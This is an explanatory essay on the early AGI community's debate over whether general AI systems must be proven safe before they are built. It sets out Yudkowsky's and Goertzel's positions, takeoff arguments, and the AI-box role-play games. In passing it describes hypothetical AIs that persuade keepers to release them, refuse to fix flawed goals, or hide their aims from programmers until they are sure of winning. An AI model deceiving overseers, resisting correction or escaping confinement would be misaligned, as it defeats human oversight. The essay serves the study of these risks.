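# The early AGI researchers' debate over building and releasing general systems before their safety is verified

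## Who took part and what they disagreed about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and reason across most of the tasks people can do, rather than just one, such as chess. Between about 2000 and 2016, a small community of researchers and enthusiasts tried to build such a machine or prepare for its arrival, and they argued over whether to go ahead before anyone could show it would be safe. Some wanted a proof first. Others thought people could learn how to make a general system safe only by building early, weak ones and observing them. A few preferred to back several teams at once, or to put the work under public control.

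### What "AGI" meant

Artificial intelligence began in the 1950s with the goal of building a thinking machine. According to Pei Wang's introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), mainstream researchers gradually turned to single domains and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. People in the AGI community saw this as a retreat. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson wrote that AI had "all but abandoned" its core subject. In *Webmind* (2001), Ben Goertzel complained that AI researchers worked almost entirely on highly specialised problems, each a small aspect of intelligence.

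Goertzel called the neglected goal "real AI", and around 2002 he nearly used that name in the title of a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. He decided against it because ordinary AI is also real. "Strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, implied that existing programs were weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind does have one. So Goertzel asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, offered "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he later learned Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in an article on future technologies and their risks.

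AGI researchers had different ideas of what intelligence is, and the differences matter for the argument about safety. Goertzel defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. This definition separates goals from the intelligence used to pursue them, so it makes sense to ask which goals a designer should put in. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources fall short. In his view, an adaptive system keeps deriving new goals from its experience, and the original ones may lose their influence. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) defined AGI as a machine at least as good as people at using resources to reach its goals in nearly every domain. Wang doubted that AGI researchers were making anything that fit this definition, and thought nobody ever would.

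### Where they met

The first group in the debate was the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute launched in the 1990s to send news to its members and let them talk, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. *A double feature on the Extropians* calls the members "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians"; transhumanists want to use technology to get past the limits of the human body and mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all belonged, and by 1996 they and others had already covered much of today's argument about AI and human extinction. The argument continues, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a new debate on AI futures between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the list.

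In March 1999 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the creation of minds smarter than human ones. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described them as wanting it "as fast as possible". His next list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that members spent much effort on whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. At some point between 2000 and 2003 he had come to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and he became the debate's best-known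 advocate of caution.

He also grew frustrated with how people on SL4 reasoned. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says this frustration led him to teach rationality. He began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and Hanson were the main writers from November 2006, and continued, from 2009, on Less Wrong, a community site that grew out of it. He hoped to find and train people there who could do safety research.

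People who were writing AGI programs met in person at a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, organised by Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein. About 40 researchers came. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said the workshop made him realise how many AI researchers had ambitions to build AGI but hid them for fear of harming their reputations. He also said that one of his own main motives was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his projects.

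The first full conference, AGI-08, followed at the University of Memphis in March 2008. AGI Conference's *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08)* (2008) lists 49 papers and a little over 90 registrations a month before the opening. Ethics and control were on the programme from the start. AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* includes one by Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj on how an AGI might develop ethically in stages, and Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) discussed the openness of AI designs. A journal followed in 2009.

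### The people, and how the camps overlapped

Six people recur throughout.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit, in July 2000 and held that designers had to solve the safety problem before anyone built an AGI.
- Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, ran the AI company Novamente and founded the AGI conference series. He wanted to build early systems and learn from them.
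- Pei Wang of Temple University edited the field's journal and compared making an AGI safe to bringing up a child.
- Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on "machine super intelligence" and co-founded the company DeepMind in 2010. He is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind and, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, leads its technical AGI safety team.
- Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worried less about machines that nobody controlled than about machines that served a rich and powerful few.
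- Luke Muehlhauser became executive director of the Singularity Institute in November 2011 and spent part of the next year drawing the others into written debates.

The researchers had worked for one another, given one another titles and sat on one another's boards. Wang had been the first paid employee of Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, and its Director of Research. Legg had also worked for Goertzel, and he won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for his thesis.

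The Singularity Institute began as a project to build AGI, and its first stated mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2008 it helped pay for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. OpenCog included a set of shared tools, a design for a complete system, and code that Novamente had spun out. *The Open Cognition Project* lists the Institute and Novamente as founding sponsors. From January 2008 the Institute paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt, and that summer Google funded eleven students. OpenCog's developers gave their long-term goal as the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", and they counted tools for AGI safety as part of it.

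Goertzel also became the Institute's Director of Research. Timelines Wiki dates the appointment to September 2007, while Goertzel connects it with the funding of OpenCog. In an October 2010 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that he never directed any research in that role apart from OpenCog, and that talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing. The relationship weakened after Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, who had overseen it, left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over. The Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer part of its focus, and Goertzel eventually gave up the title.

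This account is Goertzel's, and it is friendly to the Institute, which he was still advising in 2013. His relations with the Institute's followers were worse. When he blogged about his AGI work in 2010, many of them wrote to say they hoped OpenCog would fail, for fear it would kill everybody. He wrote the October post in response to these messages, and called their view the "Scary Idea", the claim that advanced AGI built without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

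In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the university, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

### Self-improvement, takeoff and Friendly AI

Much of the disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement, a hypothetical process that begins when an AI becomes as good at AI research as the people who made it. The AI could then improve its own design, and the new version, being a better researcher, might find improvements that its predecessor would have missed. How far and how fast this would go depends on whether each round makes the next one easier or harder, which nobody in the debate could measure.

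In a hard takeoff, a system rises from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability so fast that people cannot intervene. A slow takeoff reaches the same level but leaves people time to study the system, argue about it and perhaps stop. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but said he did not know how to estimate the odds. Many people around the Institute thought it fairly likely once an AGI passed a certain level.

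Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to people, even as it changes itself. Keeping them beneficial is the hard part, because a program that rewrites itself might also rewrite or misinterpret the goals its makers gave it. Muehlhauser described the research problem as making sure that the first self-improving machines "will be human-friendly and will stay that way". Goertzel objected that this wording assumed a good deal, above all that self-improving machines were the right thing to study. He preferred to speak of raising the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI advances.

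### Three decisions inside "release"

When people on all sides wrote about going ahead with AGI or releasing it, they could have meant any of three things: running a system that might improve itself, publishing its design or code, or putting it to use where customers, soldiers or criminals can get at it.

Researchers can publish a design, release code or run a system without doing the other two. Marcus Hutter, with whom Legg worked during his doctorate, published a mathematical model of an ideal agent called AIXI, which is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. OpenCog began releasing its code in pieces in 2008, while its developers were still preparing the first release of the framework. A laboratory could also run a powerful system privately without publishing any of its code. Running a system carries the risk that it does harm on its own. Publishing gives strangers the same power, and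 this troubled Goertzel more, because he worried that "nasty humans" might use early AGIs for destruction.

Anyone who expects a hard takeoff has a reason to treat running a system as equivalent to releasing it, whatever its makers plan to do with it afterwards, because it may escape their control soon after they switch it on. Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this with a role-playing game. In March and July 2002 he played a confined AI, each time against a different volunteer who had the power to keep it confined, and both volunteers let it out. Two games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they help explain why he put so little trust in confinement.

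### What they agreed on

In January 2012 Muehlhauser opened a written dialogue with Goertzel by listing what he took to be common ground. He put the list to Wang and Hibbard in April, adjusting the wording as he went. In substance, the final version in Muehlhauser (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, ran as follows:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology could prevent it.
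2. People can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because powerful technologies can destroy it, people often act against their own interests, and they are unlikely to halt technological progress by choice.
4. AGI will probably arrive this century.
5. AGI will greatly transform the world. It poses existential and other serious risks, and it could also be the best thing that ever happens to people if they do it right.
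6. A good outcome for humanity will take careful effort.

Wang accepted the statements "depending on what is meant by 'AGI'". Hibbard also accepted them, but noted that they were predictions and therefore uncertain. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser, 2012) opens with an earlier version of the statements, in which AGI transforms the world after "a slow or hard takeoff". The version Muehlhauser later sent to Wang left out those words.

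So none of the participants thought AGI was harmless. But the list leaves out how likely the worst case is, so two people could both agree with it even if one put the chance of human extinction at one in a hundred and the other at nine in ten. Goertzel had insisted in 2010 that showing something scary is possible is very different from arguing that it is likely.

Muehlhauser then asked both Wang and Hibbard whether the world should speed up safety research, which makes AI less likely to do harm, and slow down capability research, which makes it able to do more. Wang called the suggestion wrong, saying that only actual AI research would reveal what sort of AGI was coming, and he saw no chance of making AGI safe before knowing how to build it. Hibbard supported more safety research but thought nobody could slow capability research, since businesses, armies and governments wanted it too much.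 He preferred to put the effort into politics. Goertzel had already argued in the 2010 post for proceeding "carefully and openly" and letting theory grow along with experiment.

### Where they parted

Four questions separated people who shared all six premises, and an answer to one tended to settle the others. The first was whether anyone could prove in advance that a general system would be safe. The Institute's side thought the attempt necessary even if it looked impossible, while Goertzel and Wang doubted that any such proof could cover a real machine in the real world. The second was whether early systems would give warning by going wrong in ways that people could see and survive. A missing proof would matter less if they did, because builders could learn as they went, unless a hard takeoff came first. The third was whether to publish designs and code, which would let more people find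 faults but also let more people build the system. The fourth was whether anyone could delay AGI at all, and whether the time gained would be worth delaying cures and other benefits.

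## The view that safety must be proved first

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a superhuman AI built as soon as possible, and he had been proposing his own designs since 1997. In late 2002 he concluded that those designs, to the extent they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He and the Singularity Institute went on to argue that nobody should build an AGI until they can show it will be safe, and much of that argument responds to his own earlier views.

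### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky reached this view in stages. He later wrote that as a young man he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but thought that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. By June 2001 he had accepted that somebody would have to work at making an AI benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length design document, he tried to describe an AI that would stay Friendly however far it surpassed human ability. So he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, and he thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

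Yudkowsky was still hopeful in the document. He discussed the worry that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis might turn the solar system into computers and exterminate humanity along the way. He replied that the story frightens people because everyone who hears it recognises the behaviour as unfriendly. He thought that if designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, they might not have to compromise at all. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, called the document "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years" in a blurb on its first page.

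In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 but carried on because he did not believe on a gut level that he could fail. He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed and tolerating some risk of a fundamental mistake. When he finally worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done, he saw that the risk he had wanted to tolerate would have been fatal. He had no code and was not about to run anything, so he thought it would be vain to say that he had almost destroyed the world. But he took no comfort from this, since he had fully intended to build the AI and switch it on.

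He concluded from the episode that people who do not know how minds work cannot estimate how much a mistake would harm them, so their feeling that a risk is acceptable is worth very little. He wrote that the only policy that would have saved him was to refuse to go on "until I know positively that the ground is safe". He admitted that researchers who followed this policy would lose standing, because audiences and fellow researchers gave credit to projects with programmers at work and immediately thought less of anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code".

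This is his own account, written six years later to teach a lesson about rationality. The Institute changed course more slowly than he did and was still paying for engineers on OpenCog in 2008. By 2010, according to Goertzel, its research group was not attempting any practical AGI work.

### The argument in four premises

The best-known numbered version of the Institute's argument comes from its opponent. Goertzel could not find a clear statement of the Scary Idea anywhere, so in his 2010 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, he put one together from conversations and from what he had read online. In substance it runs:

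1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, because it is likely to move quickly towards something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
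4. A hard takeoff is very likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

It follows that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without such a design will probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that this conclusion follows from the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and the other premises much less so.

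Yudkowsky's fullest statement from those years is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume. In the draft he finished in August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. All humans fit in one tiny circle, all biological life fits in a slightly larger one, and other possible minds fill the rest of the map. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

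He used genetics to explain why people find this hard to picture. If an adaptation needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 has the full set, so evolution can hardly favour the adaptation. Complex adaptations therefore have to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Human minds all work in much the same way, and people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. This method works badly on a machine that does not think as they do.

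This argument does not imply that an AI would be hostile. Yudkowsky thought that "it could wipe us out, so it will" was as mistaken as "it could cure diseases, so it will". Both ignore what the system is trying to do, which can't be inferred from its intelligence alone. Many critics accept this point. Econlib published a later numbered version of the argument with replies from a critic, who readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

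Yudkowsky (2004) illustrated the fragility of values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with two goals that look reasonable but go wrong. An AI whose designers press a reward button whenever it pleases them might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers standing for total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In the 2006 draft, he loosely divided such mistakes into technical failure, where the builders misunderstand their own code, and philosophical failure, where the code works as they intended but they intended the wrong thing. His later paper *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* concludes that writing software to do what its users mean is itself a major technical challenge.

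Goertzel answered that human values have changed a great deal over history, already take many forms, and look fairly robust. This is a fair reply to the premise as he worded it, which described an AGI moving away from human values. But in the Less Wrong discussion of his post, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one reader pointed out that he had slightly misstated the premise. The main worry was that programmers would underestimate how complicated values are and put in something crude from the start. Also, the robustness Goertzel noticed is found in creatures who all share the same brain design, so it is weak evidence about a machine that does not.

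Hard takeoff was the subject of a separate dispute over how fast AI would improve and whether people would see trouble coming. Yudkowsky's argument for proving safety first did not require a takeoff as fast as his critics often supposed. In a short post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he calculated that a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he called that whole range a narrow window. He thought the argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years, or about 10^17 steps.

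The claim about random minds counters the idea that anything clever enough will be kind, but it does not show that any particular project will fail. The conclusion depends mainly on two other claims, that takeoff will be fast and that an unproven design would go wrong during a fast takeoff, and it needs both. If takeoff is slow, people may have time to repair an AI with bad goals, and if ordinary care is enough to give an AI good goals, a fast takeoff does no harm. Someone who gives each of these two claims an even chance ends up with a one-in-four risk of disaster, which is terrible but far from "highly likely". To get to nine in ten, they would have to put both at about 95%.

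Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable course, though he declined to give narrow estimates. He also described how development could go wrong. Researchers with only shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes increase its ability overall, but some also shift its goals slightly. Eventually it becomes able to guarantee that further changes leave its goals alone, and whatever goals it has at that point become permanent.

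### Why a first failure would be final

Most engineering gets safer because people break things and fix them. Yudkowsky thought this would not work for a self-improving AI, partly because such a system would have no reason to cooperate. In 2006 he wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he did not currently want people to die. He meant this as encouragement, because it implied that an AI with good goals and full access to its own code would have no motive to change those goals. But the same reasoning applies to bad goals. A commenter in the Less Wrong thread told someone who expected the machine to correct its own errors that an AI with a mistake in its utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, would not want to fix it. In the numbered argument on Econlib, a system built to make paperclips would also want to persuade its programmers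 that it was friendly, and would show no sign of its real aims until it was nearly certain of winning.

Testing was the other obvious remedy, but Yudkowsky explained in a conversation published by MIRI (2014) why he did not rely on it. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he did trust them, but only under the conditions they cover. If a thousand draws from a barrel went well, he would happily bet on the next draw from the same barrel under the same conditions. But a system that has behaved well in 10,000 simulations faces different conditions when it acts in the real world, and becoming superintelligent would change those conditions far more. He doubted that testing could give even 90% confidence in a whole superintelligence.

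His other worry was self-modification, because every change an AI makes to its own code could permanently corrupt its goals. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting them, and the damage is never undone, an AI that rewrites itself 5,000 times has less than a 1% chance of keeping its goals. The real number of rewrites and the real error rate are unknown, but the way small risks accumulate explains why he wanted something much stronger than a good track record.

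In 2006, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI rewriting itself might invent a change and then prove that it leaves the AI's goals intact, much as engineers prove that a chip design is correct. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does even simple multiplication, but engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. A manufacturer cannot send out a patch for a chip with 155 million transistors, so its engineers guide a theorem-proving program through a formal proof of the design, and a simple checker verifies every step. A proof of ten billion steps checked this way is as reliable as a proof of ten steps. Yudkowsky offered the approach as one possible route for AI and did not work it out in detail.

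"Provably safe" meant something weaker than the phrase suggests. In the conversation that MIRI published, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, asked about a vision system that had learned from data and that nobody could fully interpret. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to put one inside a Friendly AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the system made no decisions about how to act. He wanted rigour in the parts that choose actions and rewrite code. Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware, though he thought a superintelligence would be much harder. Amodei and Steinhardt were not persuaded that designers had to build safety in from the ground up. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove even the core of a general system safe, as strongly as he doubted the Scary Idea.

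### The reply that others will get there first

The most common practical objection was that a careful project would lose to a careless one. Yudkowsky, who had once used this argument himself, suggested in the 2008 post that AGI researchers find it persuasive because they can easily imagine a rival's name in the headlines, while their own mistake killing six billion people is not quite real to them. He argued that being the best of the available projects is no protection if the best is not good enough.

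Shane Legg replied in the comments under the post that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness first would be unlikely to win. Another commenter responded that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome, and that beating rivals only matters if a team can offer a better outcome than they can. The commenter did agree with Legg that thinking about AGI designs might teach a safety researcher something, as long as it remained a means to that end.

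The reply shows why a team without a solution should not race, but it does not address Legg's second point. If Friendliness takes longer to achieve than AGI, a cautious team that holds back protects nobody, because someone else will launch an AGI anyway.

In the 2006 chapter Yudkowsky had more or less accepted this. He expected everything to depend on the first mind to cross some threshold of ability, so somebody had to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He told Steinhardt and Amodei that he had never had much hope of giving a project that was about to destroy the world some results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders had to be that concerned about safety from the start, though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement". He therefore wanted a safe design to win the race, and he had no answer for what to do if an unsafe one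 won.

### The "random mind" exchange

Goertzel mainly attacked the claim about random minds. In 2010, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture in a course on the Singularity that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As Goertzel recalled in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds has effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that with such high stakes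 it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel said he had much the same conversation with Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Tyler Emerson and two other advocates of the Institute's view. By his account, they confidently predicted doom but, when questioned, fell back on a claim that nobody could disagree with, which annoyed him. This is only Goertzel's paraphrase, and Muehlhauser sympathised only if Goertzel was remembering correctly.

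The objection succeeds against Salamon's argument, because builders choose their designs, and the odds for a random draw can't be used to estimate the odds for a choice. It is less effective against what Yudkowsky had written. In 2004 he described the easy way to wipe out humanity as looking through AI designs for a few things that work, without necessarily understanding why, and combining them into something that can improve itself. Builders who do this aren't choosing at random, but they are choosing for ability, and they get whatever goals come with it.

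Goertzel would have said that he also meant to select for good behaviour. The main disagreement, then, was over whether an AI that behaves well while people are raising it will still have good goals once it is far more capable than they are. Neither side had evidence on this in 2010. Goertzel expected experiments with early systems to provide it, while the Institute's followers feared that one of those experiments might cause an irreversible catastrophe.

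### Muehlhauser's admission and the later books

Readers of Less Wrong looked for the written argument that Goertzel said did not exist. The closest anyone could suggest was Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, but one commenter complained that its 44 pages contained little like that argument. The same commenter noticed that most people in the thread were now defending a milder view, that disaster might be unlikely but would be bad enough to deserve great care.

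In March 2012 Goertzel asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition, and to do so in public. He did not insist on mathematics, and said an argument as careful as David Chalmers's recent philosophical paper on whether a Singularity was plausible would do. Muehlhauser replied on 11 March, stating publicly that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He promised to work through the arguments and write up those for whatever he still believed afterwards.

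This was a large concession from the Institute's executive director, though Muehlhauser conceded only that nobody had written the argument down properly. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper he had just finished with Salamon, made the more modest claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel thought this claim was almost too obvious to dispute.

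Yudkowsky took up the takeoff premise in a 2013 report on what happens when an AI reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. The titles of its closing chapters, "Three Steps Toward Formality" and "An Open Problem", suggest that he thought he had begun to formalize the question but had not resolved it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came closer to what Goertzel had asked for. Bostrom argued in the style of an analytic philosopher, from three claims: the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else; almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal; and agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and keep themselves running. He concluded that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome. This met Goertzel's demand for clarity, but "plausible" is weaker than "highly likely", and Goertzel had been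 complaining about that gap.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, closed that gap by assertion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a book for the general public in three parts: the argument, a fictional story of how disaster might happen, and advice. The argument is now about machine learning. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains, developers start with billions of random numbers and adjust each one slightly, billions of times, until the model reliably gives intelligent answers. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this produces ability without understanding. They write that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers train it.

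This is a better answer to Goertzel than the one Salamon gave at Rutgers. Developers don't pick a modern AI at random, but they select it for its outputs, and many different sets of goals could produce the same outputs. The answer also fits Yudkowsky's warning, in a 2006 chapter, about researchers who assemble algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the combined system, and trust that the result will be friendly. He was a poorer judge of which methods would succeed. In the same chapter, he compared the early hopes for neural networks to alchemy.

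The book states the Scary Idea in full in one place, under its authors' names, but it has not satisfied critics who ask for what Goertzel most wanted, a rigorous reason to think disaster likely rather than merely possible. An essay by the start-up Mechanize, discussed in the post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, argues that a claim about the results of existing training methods should come with evidence from existing models, and that Yudkowsky and Soares provide none for their central case. Lawfare's reviewer found the prose persuasive but the central thesis unproven, because it depends on three open questions.

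### Where Yudkowsky and MIRI stand in 2026

MIRI no longer proposes to build a safe AGI first. For years its plan was that it, or a project with the same standards, would develop Friendly AI. According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, MIRI changed direction mainly because of new evidence of how hard alignment is. Alignment, the term that has largely replaced Friendly AI, means getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

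The 2025 book sets out the position that Yudkowsky and Soares took into 2026. They want all AI research to stop immediately and governments to monitor powerful computers, according to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought almost the opposite. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and gives a plus only to selective support for some projects. In 2006 he still thought that halting a technology tended to require everyone's agreement, which he considered impossible. Legg's objection helps explain the change, because if safety takes longer to achieve than AGI, somebody has to hold back the other teams.

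Yudkowsky does not expect a pause of a few years to be long enough to solve alignment. He has said that he would hope to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving it. He has had this idea for a long time. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found a message from 9 December 2002, around the time Yudkowsky changed his mind, in which Yudkowsky offered his ideas on human enhancement to anyone willing to provide at least a hundred million dollars a year.

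## The view that safety can only be learned by building

Goertzel and Wang agreed with the Singularity Institute that AGI could go badly wrong, but they thought nobody could learn how to prevent this without machines to study. Goertzel expected designers to give an AGI some good values at the start and teach it the rest, and he wanted experiments to show which designs and lessons worked. Wang thought an AGI's morals would depend mostly on its upbringing and very little on its design.

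### Goertzel's early theory of machine values

In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) asked which values are likely to survive in AGIs that keep rewriting themselves, and how designers can give AGIs the values people want them to have.

Goertzel answered the first question by distinguishing basic values, which are abstract, from the derived values that a culture builds on them. Almost everyone values human life, but people who share this value disagree about abortion and capital punishment. He thought abstract values were more likely than specific rules to survive repeated self-modification.

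Goertzel made the same objection to Yudkowsky, who wanted Friendliness to humans to be an AI's top goal, with every other goal, including the AI's own survival, serving it. Goertzel thought kindness to one species was too specific to be the top goal. He expected minds to settle into a structure in which abstract ideas govern concrete ones, so an AI with a narrow top goal would sooner or later reorganise itself and might lose that goal. He admitted that this was a hypothesis, and that he and Yudkowsky were both guessing at probabilities nobody could calculate.

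For the second question, he sorted the values he wanted an AGI to have by how easily programmers could build them in. Novamente, the AGI program he was developing, had a component called a PleasureNode, roughly equivalent to the brain's pleasure signals, and the system's simplest goal was to keep it satisfied. Programmers could set the node to respond when the system created new patterns, knew a wide variety of them or preserved useful old ones, because a program can measure these things mathematically. They could not easily build in a concern for living things or for people's happiness, because a newborn AGI has no concept of life or happiness. Teachers would have to train those values in by repeatedly raising the system's pleasure when it was around happy people.

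The timing would be difficult, because once an AGI has formed its own concept of happiness, its mind may be too complicated for anyone to find that concept and connect it to pleasure. An AGI that couldn't recognise human emotions might also become superhumanly good at mathematics or weather analysis without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy. Novamente couldn't recognise human emotions, and Goertzel had put that work off for at least a couple of years. He thought the hard values had "at least a prayer of survival", and said people would understand these matters much better once they could experiment with AGIs less intelligent than humans.

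His team had already learned from building prototypes that they needed the goal of staying healthy from the start, because a program has to avoid using up all its memory as soon as it runs. An AGI could in principle work out for itself that it should stay healthy to be useful to others.

### The four-step programme

By October 2010 Goertzel had a programme of research, which he set out in his IEET post against the Scary Idea:

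1. Build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, scientists' helpers and robot butlers.
2. Study them by experiment, looking at their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Use the results, along with conceptual work, to develop a solid theory of how AGIs think and behave.
4. Let humanity decide collectively what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to hold back dangerous technologies for a while.

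Goertzel said most AI researchers already took something like this for granted. The first three steps are ordinary science, but the last is much harder to picture. He did not explain how humanity would make the decision, or how anyone would get companies and armies to wait for it. In the same post he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, so a pause does not look like a real option.

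The programme also depends on the early systems being safe to study. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. If he was right, researchers could study many AGI toddlers and butlers before anyone built something dangerous. He recognised that people who believed the Scary Idea would not accept this. He gave no argument in the post for expecting gradual progress.

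He preferred teaching values to an AGI over writing them down, because people know their own values mostly through habit, empathy and remembered events, and can put only some of this into words. He thought an AGI would learn human values best by dealing with people in real life.

The 2002 essay helps explain why he thought human values were robust. He noted that the ancient Greeks had a very different moral code from modern Americans but, in a broad sense, the same basic values. Values that survive so much reinterpretation do not need to be copied exactly, and in 2010 he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI.

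The essay also gives some support to the other side's worry that programmers would give a machine crude values from the start. Goertzel wrote that since human cultures differ so much despite their shared biology, it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect AGIs to have a morality similar to ours. The robustness he described could therefore help only after a machine had the basic values, and in 2010 nobody knew how to give it them.

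### Eight ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave the programme its most detailed form in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, where they explained how they would apply it to OpenCog. They thought nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be Friendly, so they looked for ways to make Friendliness "significantly more likely than not". One of their nine proposals is to start soon, and the other eight are about how to build and raise an AGI.

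They began with a mind that can learn ethics in all the ways people do. They matched six kinds of memory with six moral abilities and described how OpenCog would handle each.

| Kind of memory | What it adds to ethics | How OpenCog would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar earlier ones | A teacher puts the system through moral scenarios and comments on its choices; at first the system seeks the teacher's approval |
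| Sensorimotor (sensing and moving) | Feeling what someone else feels | Signs of another's emotion bring that emotional state to the centre of the system's attention |
| Declarative (facts and principles) | Reasoning about right and wrong | The system reasons, using probabilities, from moral knowledge that programmers supply or that it extracts from past lessons |
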